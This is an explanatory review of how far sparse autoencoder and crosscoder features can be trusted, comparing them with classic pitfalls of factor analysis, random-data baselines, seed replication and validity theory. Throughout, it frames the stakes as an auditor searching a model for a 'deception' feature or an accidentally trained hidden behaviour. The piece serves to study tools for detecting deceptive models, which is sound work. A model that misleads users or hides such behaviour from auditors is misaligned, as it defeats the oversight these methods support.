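In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Michael Lan and colleagues matched features from different language models by correlating their activations on the same text. They then tested whether the matched features had similar geometric relationships in the two models, for example whether features close together in one were also close together in the other. The similarity was much higher than for randomly paired features, particularly in the middle layers.

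This suggests that different models organise some concepts in similar ways, but a match between individual features can be trivial. Two features that are active on percent signs will correlate almost perfectly, because both models are given the same text. Matches are more informative for concepts that do not depend on particular words.

Crosscoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, avoid separate matching by training one set of features for both models. With activations h₁ and h₂ on the same token, a crosscoder computes

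z = σ(U₁h₁ + U₂h₂ + b)

ĥ₁ = D₁z + c₁ and ĥ₂ = D₂z + c₂

Each feature has one activation but two decoder vectors, one for each model. If both vectors are long, the feature is shared. If one is close to zero, the feature seems to belong only to the other model.

Statisticians have a similar method for separating factors that several studies share from factors specific to one study. For study m, the linear version is

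x = Φz + Λₘζ + ε

where Φ contains the shared loadings and Λₘ contains those specific to the study. Moran and Krishnan (2026), in *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis*, point out that this model can fail to identify which factors are shared. The analyst can move every column of Φ into each study's own loadings and set Φ to zero. The implied correlations stay the same, but now the studies seem to have nothing in common. Moran and Krishnan prove that their sparse, nonlinear version can separate the two kinds of factor under its assumptions.

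Crosscoders with an L1 penalty have a related problem, because the penalty does not favor one shared feature over two separate features, one for each model. The penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the sum of the lengths of its decoder vectors. For a concept with activation 3 and a decoder vector of length 1 in each model, a shared feature has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6, and two separate features have a total penalty of 3 + 3 = 6. TopK does favor the shared feature, because it counts one active feature instead of two.

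Researchers can use crosscoders to find what further training added to a model. In 2025 Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. L1 crosscoders made some features look specific to the chat model when the base model had them too. BatchTopK crosscoders greatly reduced this problem. The remaining chat-specific features included ones for refusing requests and detecting false information.

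Researchers have since extended the method to models with different architectures. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken reserved some of the crosscoder's features for each model alone. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B. Reserving features makes the crosscoder more likely to learn differences, so researchers still need to check that the other model lacks each feature.

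A feature that appears in several independently trained models is unlikely to be a quirk of one of them. It may reflect the language they all learned from, or a solution that training tends to find. But an auditor usually wants to know about one model, and a hidden behaviour that its developers accidentally trained into it should not appear in others. If the "deception" feature returns under new seeds and on new text but is missing from other models, it may be what the auditor is looking for.

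## What random data and random networks can produce

A factor or a feature can look convincing even when it reflects no real structure. Researchers therefore compare their results with a null baseline, which is what the same procedure produces when there is no structure to find. Psychologists have long tested factor analysis on objects whose structure they already knew, and in the 1960s researchers also tried it on random numbers. Interpretability researchers have recently run similar tests with random networks.

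### Sixty-three metal boxes

*Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis* (Armstrong, 1967) describes a fictional researcher, Tom Swift, who has to classify 63 solid metal boxes without knowing any geometry or metallurgy. Swift measures 11 properties of each box. Five of them (length, width, thickness, density and cost per pound) determine the other six, such as volume and weight.

Swift extracts principal components, keeps those that account for more variance than a single measurement does, and rotates them. He gets three components, which account for 90.7% of the variance, and names them compactness, intensity and shortness. Compactness combines thickness with volume, weight and several other measurements, and intensity combines density with cost. When Swift adds nine more properties, such as hardness and boiling point, he gets five components and calls them impressiveness, cohesiveness,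 intensity, transference and length.

Armstrong concluded that researchers can't judge the factors they find unless they have stated a theory beforehand. Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, blamed Swift's methods instead. He used principal components, which mix the variance that measurements share with the variance specific to each. His rotation also forced the components to be uncorrelated, although Armstrong had generated the boxes so that wide ones tended to be thick and long too. Factor analysis also assumes that each measurement is a weighted sum of the factors, but volume is a product of three dimensions.

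Preacher and MacCallum used a proper factor model, allowed the factors to correlate, and found four factors in a reconstruction of the data. Three were clearly thickness, width and length, and the fourth combined density with cost per pound. The better methods recovered most of the structure, but the data contained too few measurements of density and cost to separate them.

Preacher and MacCallum also repeated Swift's original steps on the reconstructed data and got the same three components with similar loadings. So the "compactness" component replicated, even though it was a by-product of the method.

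### Names for random numbers

Armstrong and Soelberg (1968), in *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis*, analysed a table of random numbers, which they presented as the ratings that 50 employees had given their supervisors on 20 traits. They assigned the trait names before the analysis and ran it only once. The usual factor-analysis steps produced nine factors, which accounted for 71% of the variance and were easy to name. One had high loadings for "warm", "active", "enthusiastic" and "ambitious", so they called it social leadership.

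Random numbers produce factors because small samples contain accidental correlations. With 50 people, the correlation between two unrelated traits has a standard error of about 0.14. Twenty traits make 190 pairs, so about ten correlations will be statistically significant at the 5% level by chance. Factor analysis then groups the traits that happen to correlate.

Armstrong and Soelberg also checked 46 published studies and found that 30 reported no measure of their factors' reliability. They recommended splitting the sample in two, writing down the expected factors in advance, or analysing random data of the same size. They acknowledged that factors can match prior expectations by chance, and cited a 1967 paper by the psychologist John Horn on subjectivity in factor analysis.

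A seed test would not have revealed that the ratings were random, because repeating the analysis on the same 50 rows from a different random start would normally return the same nine factors. A second table of random numbers would give different factors.

### Parallel analysis

Horn had already proposed parallel analysis, which uses random data as a baseline, in 1965. It works with eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each component accounts for. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to the number of tests. Swift's rule was to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1.

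If the tests are uncorrelated in the population, every eigenvalue of their population correlation matrix is exactly 1. But in a sample, accidental correlations push about half of the eigenvalues above 1 and the rest below, as slides from the Psychometric Society (2016) explain. This is why Armstrong and Soelberg got nine factors from 20 random traits.

Parallel analysis replaces the fixed cutoff with the values that random data would give:

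1. Generate many sets of random data with the same number of people and tests as the real data.
2. Calculate the eigenvalues of each set and sort them from largest to smallest.
3. Average the largest eigenvalues across the sets, then the second largest, and so on.
4. Keep the real components whose eigenvalues exceed the average at the same rank.

In Horn's example, with 65 tests and 297 people, the older rule kept 16 components and parallel analysis kept nine. For 20 unrelated traits measured in 50 people, the largest eigenvalue is typically about 2.4. The older rule would keep a first component with an eigenvalue of 2, even though chance alone typically produces a larger one.

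Parallel analysis can also keep more factors than the older rule. For the metal boxes, Preacher and MacCallum used a version based only on the variance the measurements share, and it supported four factors instead of the three Swift had kept.

A factor that passes this test reflects correlations that are unlikely to be accidental, but its axes may still be wrong because every rotation of the factors passes equally well.

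### Rotating one study towards another

Procrustes rotation, which psychologists often use before calculating congruence, takes its name from the innkeeper in Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to fit the bed. If A contains one study's loadings and B contains the target loadings, it finds the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises

‖AQ − B‖²

Rotating A does not change the sum of its squared loadings, so minimising this distance is the same as maximising the sum of the products of matching loadings in AQ and B. For each factor, the sum of these products is the numerator of the congruence coefficient. The procedure therefore comes close to maximising the coefficients that the analyst will report as evidence of agreement. *Orthogonal procrustes rotation maximizing congruence* (Brokken, 1983) presents a version that maximises the sum of the coefficients directly, and it gave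 slightly higher values.

The effect can be large. Suppose two studies each find five factors, and the two sets of loadings are unrelated. Suppose also that within each study, the columns of loadings are at right angles to each other. Before rotation, the congruence between the two studies' factors averages zero. The table shows the approximate average after the best rotation.

| Number of tests | Average congruence of five unrelated factors after rotation |
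|---|---|
| 10 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 43 | 0.29 |

The rotation has the same freedom in each case, so it can fit a smaller number of tests more closely by chance. The psychologist Sampo Paunonen published chance values for orthogonal Procrustes rotation in 1997 so that analysts could allow for this.

There is still a good case for the method because it removes differences that come only from the choice of axes. Robert McCrae and colleagues defended it in 1996 because the main alternative, confirmatory factor analysis, fitted the Big Five poorly even where the factors seemed to replicate.

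High congruence after rotation is meaningful only to the extent that it exceeds the chance value. The Tsimane rated themselves on 43 statements, and their average congruence with the American factors after rotation was 0.62. This is far below the usual standard of 0.90 but far above the chance value of 0.29, so their factors were probably related to the American ones. That chance value is for random directions, which real loadings are not, so a better baseline would be to shuffle the statements in one study and repeat the rotation.

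Matching SAE features one by one involves no rotation, so this inflation affects only comparisons of whole subspaces.

### Describing the features of a random transformer

Describing the features of a network that has learned nothing is the closest SAE equivalent of naming factors in random numbers. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several random versions. One used the model's weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the vectors that represent input and output tokens.

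For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen features. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in passages were the ones that activated the feature. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped on the largest model, but the random versions scored noticeably lower on the smallest. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for trained and random versions.

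Descriptions of features in a random network can be accurate. The network receives the same input vector every time the word "lock" appears, so its activations on that word have something in common. An SAE can assign a feature to this shared pattern, and "the word 'lock'" is a correct description of that feature. To remove this regularity, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector. The description scores fell almost to chance, even though the rest of the model was fully trained.

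A short calculation shows how sparse structure can survive a random layer. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of feature activations. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the output is

Wx = (WD)z

The dictionary changes from D to WD, but z stays the same, so the same features are active on the same inputs. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with such a function, they could encode the output quite sparsely even when the input was plain noise. Random networks may therefore create some sparse structure as well as preserve it. They did not determine which effect explains the results for transformers.

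Another measure did separate trained from random models. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In random models the spread was generally lower, and most features responded to one or a few tokens.

A good average description score is not evidence that a model has learned anything, though some individual features would be hard to get from a random network. An auditor could check whether a "deception" feature is active on many different ways of misleading someone or only on words such as "lie" and "deceive", since a random network could easily produce the narrower kind.

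### Freezing part of the SAE

Another kind of baseline keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested three such baselines, mainly on Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of 73,728 features:

- a frozen decoder, whose decoder vectors are random and never change;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose vectors can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting positions;
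- a frozen encoder, whose encoder vectors are random, so that training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on several standard tests. The best baseline scored 0.87 for automatic description, against 0.90 for the trained SAE. In sparse probing, which tests how well a single feature detects a concept such as positive sentiment, the best baseline scored 0.69 and the trained SAE 0.72, where guessing gives 0.50. Causal editing tests whether swapping feature activations can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The best baseline scored 0.73 on this test and the trained SAE 0.72.

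These comparisons use whichever baseline did best on each test, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all of them. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
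| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Across two language models and two types of SAE, the team made 30 comparisons on each measure. Full training was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for single-feature probing and in 20 for causal editing. Training helps, but often by so little that a high score alone is weak evidence that the features are right.

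The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a great deal despite its random start. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting position can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is the start and u is a direction at right angles to r that can be learned in training. If u is a true feature of the model, the vector has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start would almost never have a cosine of 0.8 or more with a given true feature, but the vector could still reach a cosine of 0.6 with that feature through training.

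A stricter version supports their argument better. When they required each vector to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, which limits the learned part to 0.31 of the vector's length, the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

In both decoder baselines, the encoder trains freely, and it determines when a feature is active, which is what the description test measures. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had a description score above 0.7. Description scores therefore depend on what the encoder has learned, though they are a poor test of the decoder.

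### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

The same team tested whether SAEs find the right features by using artificial data, where the right features are known. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active in each sample, and gave every SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned feature.

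In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAE types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. Given the frequencies the team used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations. An SAE can explain much of the variance while missing nearly every rare feature, including any that an auditor is looking for.

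TopK's advantage may be specific to artificial data. On Gemma, the frozen versions of TopK were about as competitive with the trained SAE as the frozen versions of the other SAE types were.

### Stability on a random network

Reproducibility across seeds is a better test of whether the language model's training mattered than the scores of automatic feature descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same SAE settings. They call this a dead-salmon baseline, after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. In the trained GPT-2, a large share of features was stable across a wide range of cosine thresholds. In the random one, most features were unstable, but automatic descriptions could still score highly.

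Heap and colleagues' results suggest a possible reason, which neither team tested. Features of a random network may mostly track individual tokens, and each dictionary had only 16,384 features for GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens. If so, different runs could cover different tokens, or group them differently, and still reconstruct the activations about equally well.

The control makes it unlikely that the SAE's design or GPT-2's architecture alone produces stability, because both were the same in the random network. A feature that reappears under new seeds is therefore less likely to be an accident of the SAE's starting weights and probably depends on something GPT-2 learned.

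But some mistakes recur in every run. Swift's "compactness" reappeared because the same steps introduce the same bias each time. An SAE can likewise make the same error under every seed if sparsity favours an incorrect dictionary, such as the earlier one whose "animal" feature is never active on text about dogs.

The collapse is also a result about the whole dictionary, so it doesn't show that every stable feature depends on training. A very common word could have a stable feature in a random network too. To check a particular feature, an auditor could train SAEs on a copy of the model with random weights and look for a feature that is active on the same tokens. If there is a close match, the original feature may reflect only the words in the text.

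### Agreement from a shared start

As explained earlier, runs that share their starting weights can agree even if they learn nothing in common. Take two SAEs whose decoder vectors both end at a cosine of 0.8 with a shared start r, the limit for the soft-frozen decoder. The trained vectors are

w₁ = 0.8r + 0.6u₁ and w₂ = 0.8r + 0.6u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the directions in which the two runs moved, both at right angles to r. Their cosine is

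w₁ · w₂ = 0.64 + 0.36(u₁ · u₂)

If the two changes are independent, u₁ · u₂ is close to zero and the cosine is about 0.64. This is higher than the average of 0.47 between separately seeded ReLU SAEs on Pythia 160M.

Different starting weights can cause the opposite error. If two soft-frozen SAEs have unrelated starts but both move as far as they can towards the same true feature, their vectors have a cosine of only 0.36. That is lower than the cosine between two runs that share a start but learned unrelated things.

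This can matter in practice because decoder vectors may move slowly. Korznikov and colleagues found that after a tenth of its training, a JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.82, close to its final 0.86, while its decoder vectors still had cosine similarities of around 0.8 with their random starting values. They also gave all their SAEs the same starting weights, which is fair for comparing methods, but a fair seed test would need different ones.

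If the starting weights are available, an auditor can correct for them with the formula for a partial correlation, which statisticians use to compare two variables after removing the influence of a third. Let c₁ and c₂ be the cosines of the two trained vectors with their shared start, and c₁₂ the cosine between them. The agreement between the learned parts is

(c₁₂ − c₁c₂) / √((1 − c₁²)(1 − c₂²))

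With c₁ = c₂ = 0.8, an observed cosine of 0.64 gives 0, and one of 0.82 gives 0.5. Without the starting weights, the auditor can't calculate this and needs to train another SAE from a new seed.

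## Whether a feature that replicates is real

Suppose a "deception" feature returns under every seed and has no counterpart in a copy of the model with random weights. An auditor may want to call it real, which could mean at least four things:

- The feature is reproducible, so it is not an accident of one training run.
- The feature is present in the activations, which means that they carry the information it tracks.
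- The model uses that information in its later computation.
- The label is correct, so the feature tracks what people mean by "deception".

Calling a feature real can mean that it is present in the model's activations, that the model uses it, or that its label is correct, and a feature can be real in one sense but not another. A model's activations may encode whether a text has British or American spelling, and every SAE may find this feature even if no later layer uses it. A "deception" feature may strongly affect the output but respond to quoted speech rather than deception. A feature that only one run finds may still be present, used and correctly labelled. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies using similar distinctions, considering whether features are interpretable, faithful to the model's mechanism,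 and useful for changing its behaviour.

### The argument from replication

The argument that replication shows a feature to be real usually goes like this:

1. Accidents of training do not recur in independent runs.
2. This feature recurs in independent runs.
3. Therefore, this feature is not an accident of training.
4. Therefore, this feature is real.

The first premise has good support if the runs are independent. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most features did not reappear across runs. The second premise depends on how close a match has to be, since a cosine of 0.7 leaves about half of a vector's squared length unmatched. If both premises hold, the feature is reproducible.

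Calling a replicated feature "real" in any other sense requires explaining why the runs agree. Runs that differ only in their seed share the model's activations, the training text, the SAE's design and its sparsity rule. If the activations explain the agreement, the feature is present in them. But the sparsity rule can produce agreement on the wrong feature, as with the dictionary whose "animal" feature is never active on text about dogs.

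Replication gives even less support to the claim that the model uses the feature. Ordinary SAE training depends only on how well the SAE reconstructs the activations, so a direction that later layers don't use can reappear across runs as reliably as one they depend on. A feature's label is assigned after training, so replication can't show that the label is correct either.

### Thomson's dice

Spearman inferred from a regular pattern in the correlations among mental tests that all the tests share a general factor. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) used dice to produce the same pattern without a general factor.

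Each die stood for one small ability, and a boy's score on a test was the total of the dice assigned to that test. There were ten tests and 145 dice. 109 dice counted towards only one test and 36 counted towards several, though none counted towards more than five. For example, one test had 20 dice and another had 21, with five in common, so their expected correlation was 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24. Thomson and some students threw all 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys. Spearman's criterion, which should be close to 1 if there is a general factor, averaged 1.04.

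Thomson had chosen which dice the tests shared, and Spearman objected to this. Thomson replied that a psychologist who finds the pattern in real tests can't rule out such an arrangement. In later versions of the theory, chance determined the overlap. Suppose the mind contains N independent "bonds", Thomson's deliberately vague word for small causes of performance. Test i draws on a random fraction pᵢ of them, and the score is their sum. Two tests then share about pᵢpⱼN bonds, and their correlation is

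rᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼN / √(pᵢN × pⱼN) = √(pᵢpⱼ)

Suppose there are 10,000 bonds, and two tests use fractions of 0.64 and 0.49 of them. The tests then use 6,400 and 4,900 bonds and share about 3,136, which gives a correlation of 0.56. A third test with a fraction of 0.36 has correlations of 0.48 and 0.42 with the first two. One factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the square roots of the fractions, fits all three correlations exactly, although no single ability underlies the tests.

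One factor can fit almost any three positive correlations, so three tests are too easy to fit. But one factor fits just as well when we add a fourth test with a fraction of 0.25, whose correlations with the others are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Under a one-factor model, if we split four tests into two pairs and multiply the two pairs' correlations, the product must be the same for every split. Here 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168.

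This factor would also pass the usual replication tests. A new sample of people would give the same loadings apart from sampling error, and the congruence between studies would be close to 1.

The total of all a person's bonds satisfies the factor model's equations. It correlates 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 with the four tests and accounts for all the correlations among them. In a commentary on the dispute, Tredoux (2025) treats this kind of equivalence as a reason to side with Spearman. On this view, a bond that can help with any test is already a piece of general ability, so Thomson's theory assumes g in small pieces. Tredoux adds that chance doesn't create the pattern, because the fractions determine the loadings and Thomson assumed the fractions.

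Thomson did not accept that the theory only made g composite, and said in 1949 that the causes behind factors were "an inextricable tangle". The two views differ because two people with the same total can have mostly different bonds, so a scientist looking for one brain property that matched the factor would not find it. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) similarly shows that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

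Thomson's counterexample undermines Spearman's inference but does not show that g is unreal. In the 1916 paper, Thomson warns readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction.

SAEs could produce a similar feature. Suppose a model detects misleading text through 25 separate cues, such as flattery or a missing date, whose directions are all at right angles to each other. Each misleading passage activates a random 16 of them, each with activation 1. If an SAE has only one feature available for such passages, the best choice is the average of the 25 directions, which captures 64% of the squared length of each passage's activation vector. Every well-trained run would find this "deception" feature, even if the model has no variable for deception and later layers read each cue separately. Nobody has shown that real "deception" features arise this way, but Leask and colleagues split an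 SAE feature for Einstein into parts, which suggests that composite features are common enough to worry about.

### Abilities that help each other grow

van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, cite three objections to Thomson's theory. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g. Some closely related tests, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards, have only modest correlations. And brain damage can impair one specific ability, where the theory predicts general impairment. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017) still considers the theory hard to dismiss, because it seems impossible to write a test that draws on only one process.

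van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different way to get correlations without a general factor, which they call mutualism. Abilities start out uncorrelated, but each helps the others to grow. A better memory helps a child learn words, for instance, and more words help the child remember. They borrowed the mathematics from models of species in an ecosystem. The growth of ability xᵢ is

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

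where the sum covers all the other abilities. Kᵢ is the level that the ability would reach by itself, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i.

They simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, with every Mᵢⱼ set to 0.05 and the Kᵢ uncorrelated. Growth stops when each ability equals its own K plus 0.05 times the sum of the other 15. If every K is 3, every ability ends at 12. Raising the K for any one ability, such as memory, by 1 raises that ability by 1.14 and each of the others by 0.19.

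The final correlations were around 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well, with high loadings on every ability. A second simulation, in which the abilities did not interact but their K values had correlations of 0.5, gave almost the same factor analysis results. In the mutualism model, one person may get a high factor score because of an exceptional memory, another may get a similar score because of exceptional language ability, and a third may do so because none of their abilities is weak.

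Data on how people change can help separate these explanations, whereas more samples of adults tested once would not. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, Kievit and colleagues (2017) studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism predicts both effects, and it fitted the changes better than a g model. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019) found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8. Their simulations showed that if a rival model had been true, data of this kind would have favoured it with a probability close to 100%.

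This is good evidence that abilities interact, but the studies covered only two abilities, compared with 16 in the simulation, and abilities could interact even if there is also a general factor. The studies made progress because they measured something for which the theories predict different results.

### The argument from failure to replicate

The reverse argument is that real features recur, so a feature that does not recur is not real. This works reasonably well for features of common concepts but badly for features of rare ones. Suppose a feature has a 50% chance of being real, and that accidents of training return in 5% of new runs. If a real feature of a common concept would return in 95% of runs, one failure to return lowers the probability that the feature is real to 5%. If a real feature of a rare concept would return in only 30% of runs, one failure lowers the probability only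 to 42%.

Limited capacity can also keep genuine features from returning. Suppose a model has 100 equally useful concepts and each SAE has room for a random 60. All the features are genuine, but 40% of those in one run are missing from the next. If there is room for only 10, 43% of a run's features are missing from all of eight further runs. Many of the features that Paulo and Belrose found in only one of nine runs could therefore be genuine concepts that the other runs had no room for. However, such features would all return with enough seeds, whereas the curve that best fitted Paulo and Belrose's data levelled off above zero.

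Two runs may also find the same subspace but describe it with different axes. The subspace is then present in the activations, but no feature in it is special unless the model processes one direction differently from the others. For example, a later layer might apply a threshold along one axis. That axis would be real in the sense that the model uses it, even if most SAE runs find a different one.

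### Reliability and validity

Psychologists distinguish a test's reliability, which is how consistent its results are, from its validity, which is whether it measures what it should. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) puts the two on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait with methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between two attempts with methods as different as possible. Two SAEs that differ only in their seed are about as similar as two methods can be, so their agreement is evidence of reliability.

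Campbell and Fiske also wanted measures of different traits to correlate only weakly. They discuss a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive. The courtesy ratings had a reliability of 0.82, but they correlated 0.74 with the honesty ratings and only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. The children agreed on something, perhaps on whom they liked, but there is little evidence that it was courtesy.

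A "deception" feature could fail in the same way. It might have a correlation of 0.9 with its counterpart in another run, 0.8 with a feature for fiction, and 0.2 with a classifier trained on labelled lies. Training with more seeds would only confirm that the feature replicates.

Reliability can conflict with accurate reconstruction. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs but explained less of the variance. Neither stability nor accurate reconstruction guarantees validity. An SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong features, and a dictionary made up of the coordinate axes of activation space would agree perfectly between runs because it needs no training.

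A feature that appears in one training run out of nine could still be an excellent detector of deception. In test theory, a test's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability, because random error changes the scores each time. A test with a reliability of 0.49, for example, can't have a correlation above 0.7 with the trait it measures. This limit doesn't apply to the feature, because although the training procedure is unreliable, the trained encoder gives the same output every time it processes the same activation.

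### How much reality to claim

Paulo and Belrose take the cautious view that an SAE's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. They argue that activation space can be usefully divided into categories in many ways, and that those categories can be divided further. This explains why equally good runs produce different features, but it also means giving up the early hope of a complete list of features. Their results do not show that every feature is just a convenient way to divide the space, since some features appeared in all nine runs.

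Song and colleagues are more optimistic and think better methods can largely fix disagreement between runs. They want researchers to put consistency first, because it is hard to build on findings about one run's features if nobody else can find those features. In their artificial data, dictionaries that agreed more with one another tended to be closer to the true one. However, they generated those data from a true dictionary, and whether a language model has one is disputed. Consistency is a reasonable requirement for claims about "the" features of a model, but requiring it for every use of a feature would rule out rare features that detect something important.

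Peeters defends a position between usefulness and realism. We are justified in treating factors as real if the factor model adequately describes the process that generated the data and its factor scores are successful. Peeters sums this up as "if it works, it works". We don't need a name for the factor, and a name does not show that it exists. But most of the argument depends on the first condition. The one-factor model fits Thomson's bonds perfectly but misrepresents what generated the scores. The matching condition for SAEs, exact sparsity in the model's activations, is also unproven.

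Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that a factor model makes sense only if the factor exists independently of the scores, so psychologists who use one can't easily avoid realism. A good fit is evidence for the factor but can't prove that it exists, because many processes could produce the same data. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), they define a test as valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores.

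By this standard, a feature's activation is a poor candidate for a cause. Borsboom (2006) points out that principal component scores are calculated from test scores, so they can't have caused those scores. The same applies to feature activations, which the encoder calculates. If anything caused the model to mislead the user, it was something inside the model that the feature tracks, and the auditor needs evidence that it exists.

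Construct validity, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, introduced, demands less. On this account a concept gets its meaning from a network of predicted relations to other things, and a test is valid to the extent that its scores follow the predictions. For a "deception" feature, the network might include these:

- The feature is more active when the model states a falsehood after giving the right answer elsewhere than when it makes an honest mistake.
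- It is not active merely because a story contains a liar.
- It becomes more active after someone trains the model to mislead users.
- Removing it changes the model's false statements more than its true ones.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, prefers this account to Borsboom's for testing abilities such as reasoning. Freiesleben thinks it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, and notes that interpretability research has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. Borsboom objects that few psychological terms have networks detailed enough to pick out one thing. Freiesleben replies that researchers can easily run many more tests on the same language model than on the same person, because people get tired of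 being tested.

I don't expect an auditor to settle the dispute about realism, but the network of predictions is useful whichever side is right. Each prediction is a test that the feature could fail even if it replicated in another seed. A network of correlations alone remains open to Thomson's objection, so some of the predictions should be about the effects of changing the model's activations.

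### What interventions add

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* compares two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. Weighing them again won't show which one it is, but a magnet will. Similarly, repeating an SAE run doesn't show whether the model uses a feature. To test that, a researcher can remove the feature from the activations, or add it, and see whether the output changes.

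The paper distinguishes three kinds of evidence, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. The first is that an activation predicts refusal, so a researcher can read refusal from the activation's layer. The second is that changing the activation changes how often the model refuses on the prompts tested. The third is evidence of what would have happened on one particular prompt if the activation had been different, which neither of the first two provides. A good automatic description of a feature is evidence of the first kind, because it only predicts when the feature is active.

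Borsboom and colleagues describe a similar problem in psychology. Suppose 70% of people at a certain level of intelligence answer a question correctly. Each of them might have a 70% chance of answering correctly, or 70% of them might always answer correctly and the rest never. Giving the test once to many people can't distinguish these cases. Similarly, an auditor who removes a feature and sees lies fall from 20 in 100 answers to 10 knows only the net change. Removing the feature may have prevented 10 lies, or prevented 15 and caused 5 new ones.

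Interventions also need controls, because removing almost anything may do some damage. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares features that seem to have a clear meaning with control features from the same layer. Each control is active at the same position in the same prompt as the feature it is matched to, and their decoder vectors differ in length by at most 5%. Removing the meaningful features had a clearly larger effect on the words they were about than removing the controls did. This is better evidence than an effect measured without controls, although the test used only the prompt on which each meaningful feature was most active.

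*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a toy model with known features to check whether an intervention hits its target. It divides the effect on the intended feature by the effect on the others, so a ratio near 1 means general damage. The study also shows that a match can mislead. A decoder vector can point in exactly the right direction even though the encoder never activates the feature when it should. In one check, a matched vector pointed the opposite way to the true feature, so adding it pushed the output below zero, where the toy model cuts it off, and the measured effect was exactly 0.

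### Why a good intervention score is not enough

An intervention can succeed even with the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with partly random, frozen weights could match fully trained ones on causal editing, so a high score on that test does not show that training found the variables the model uses.

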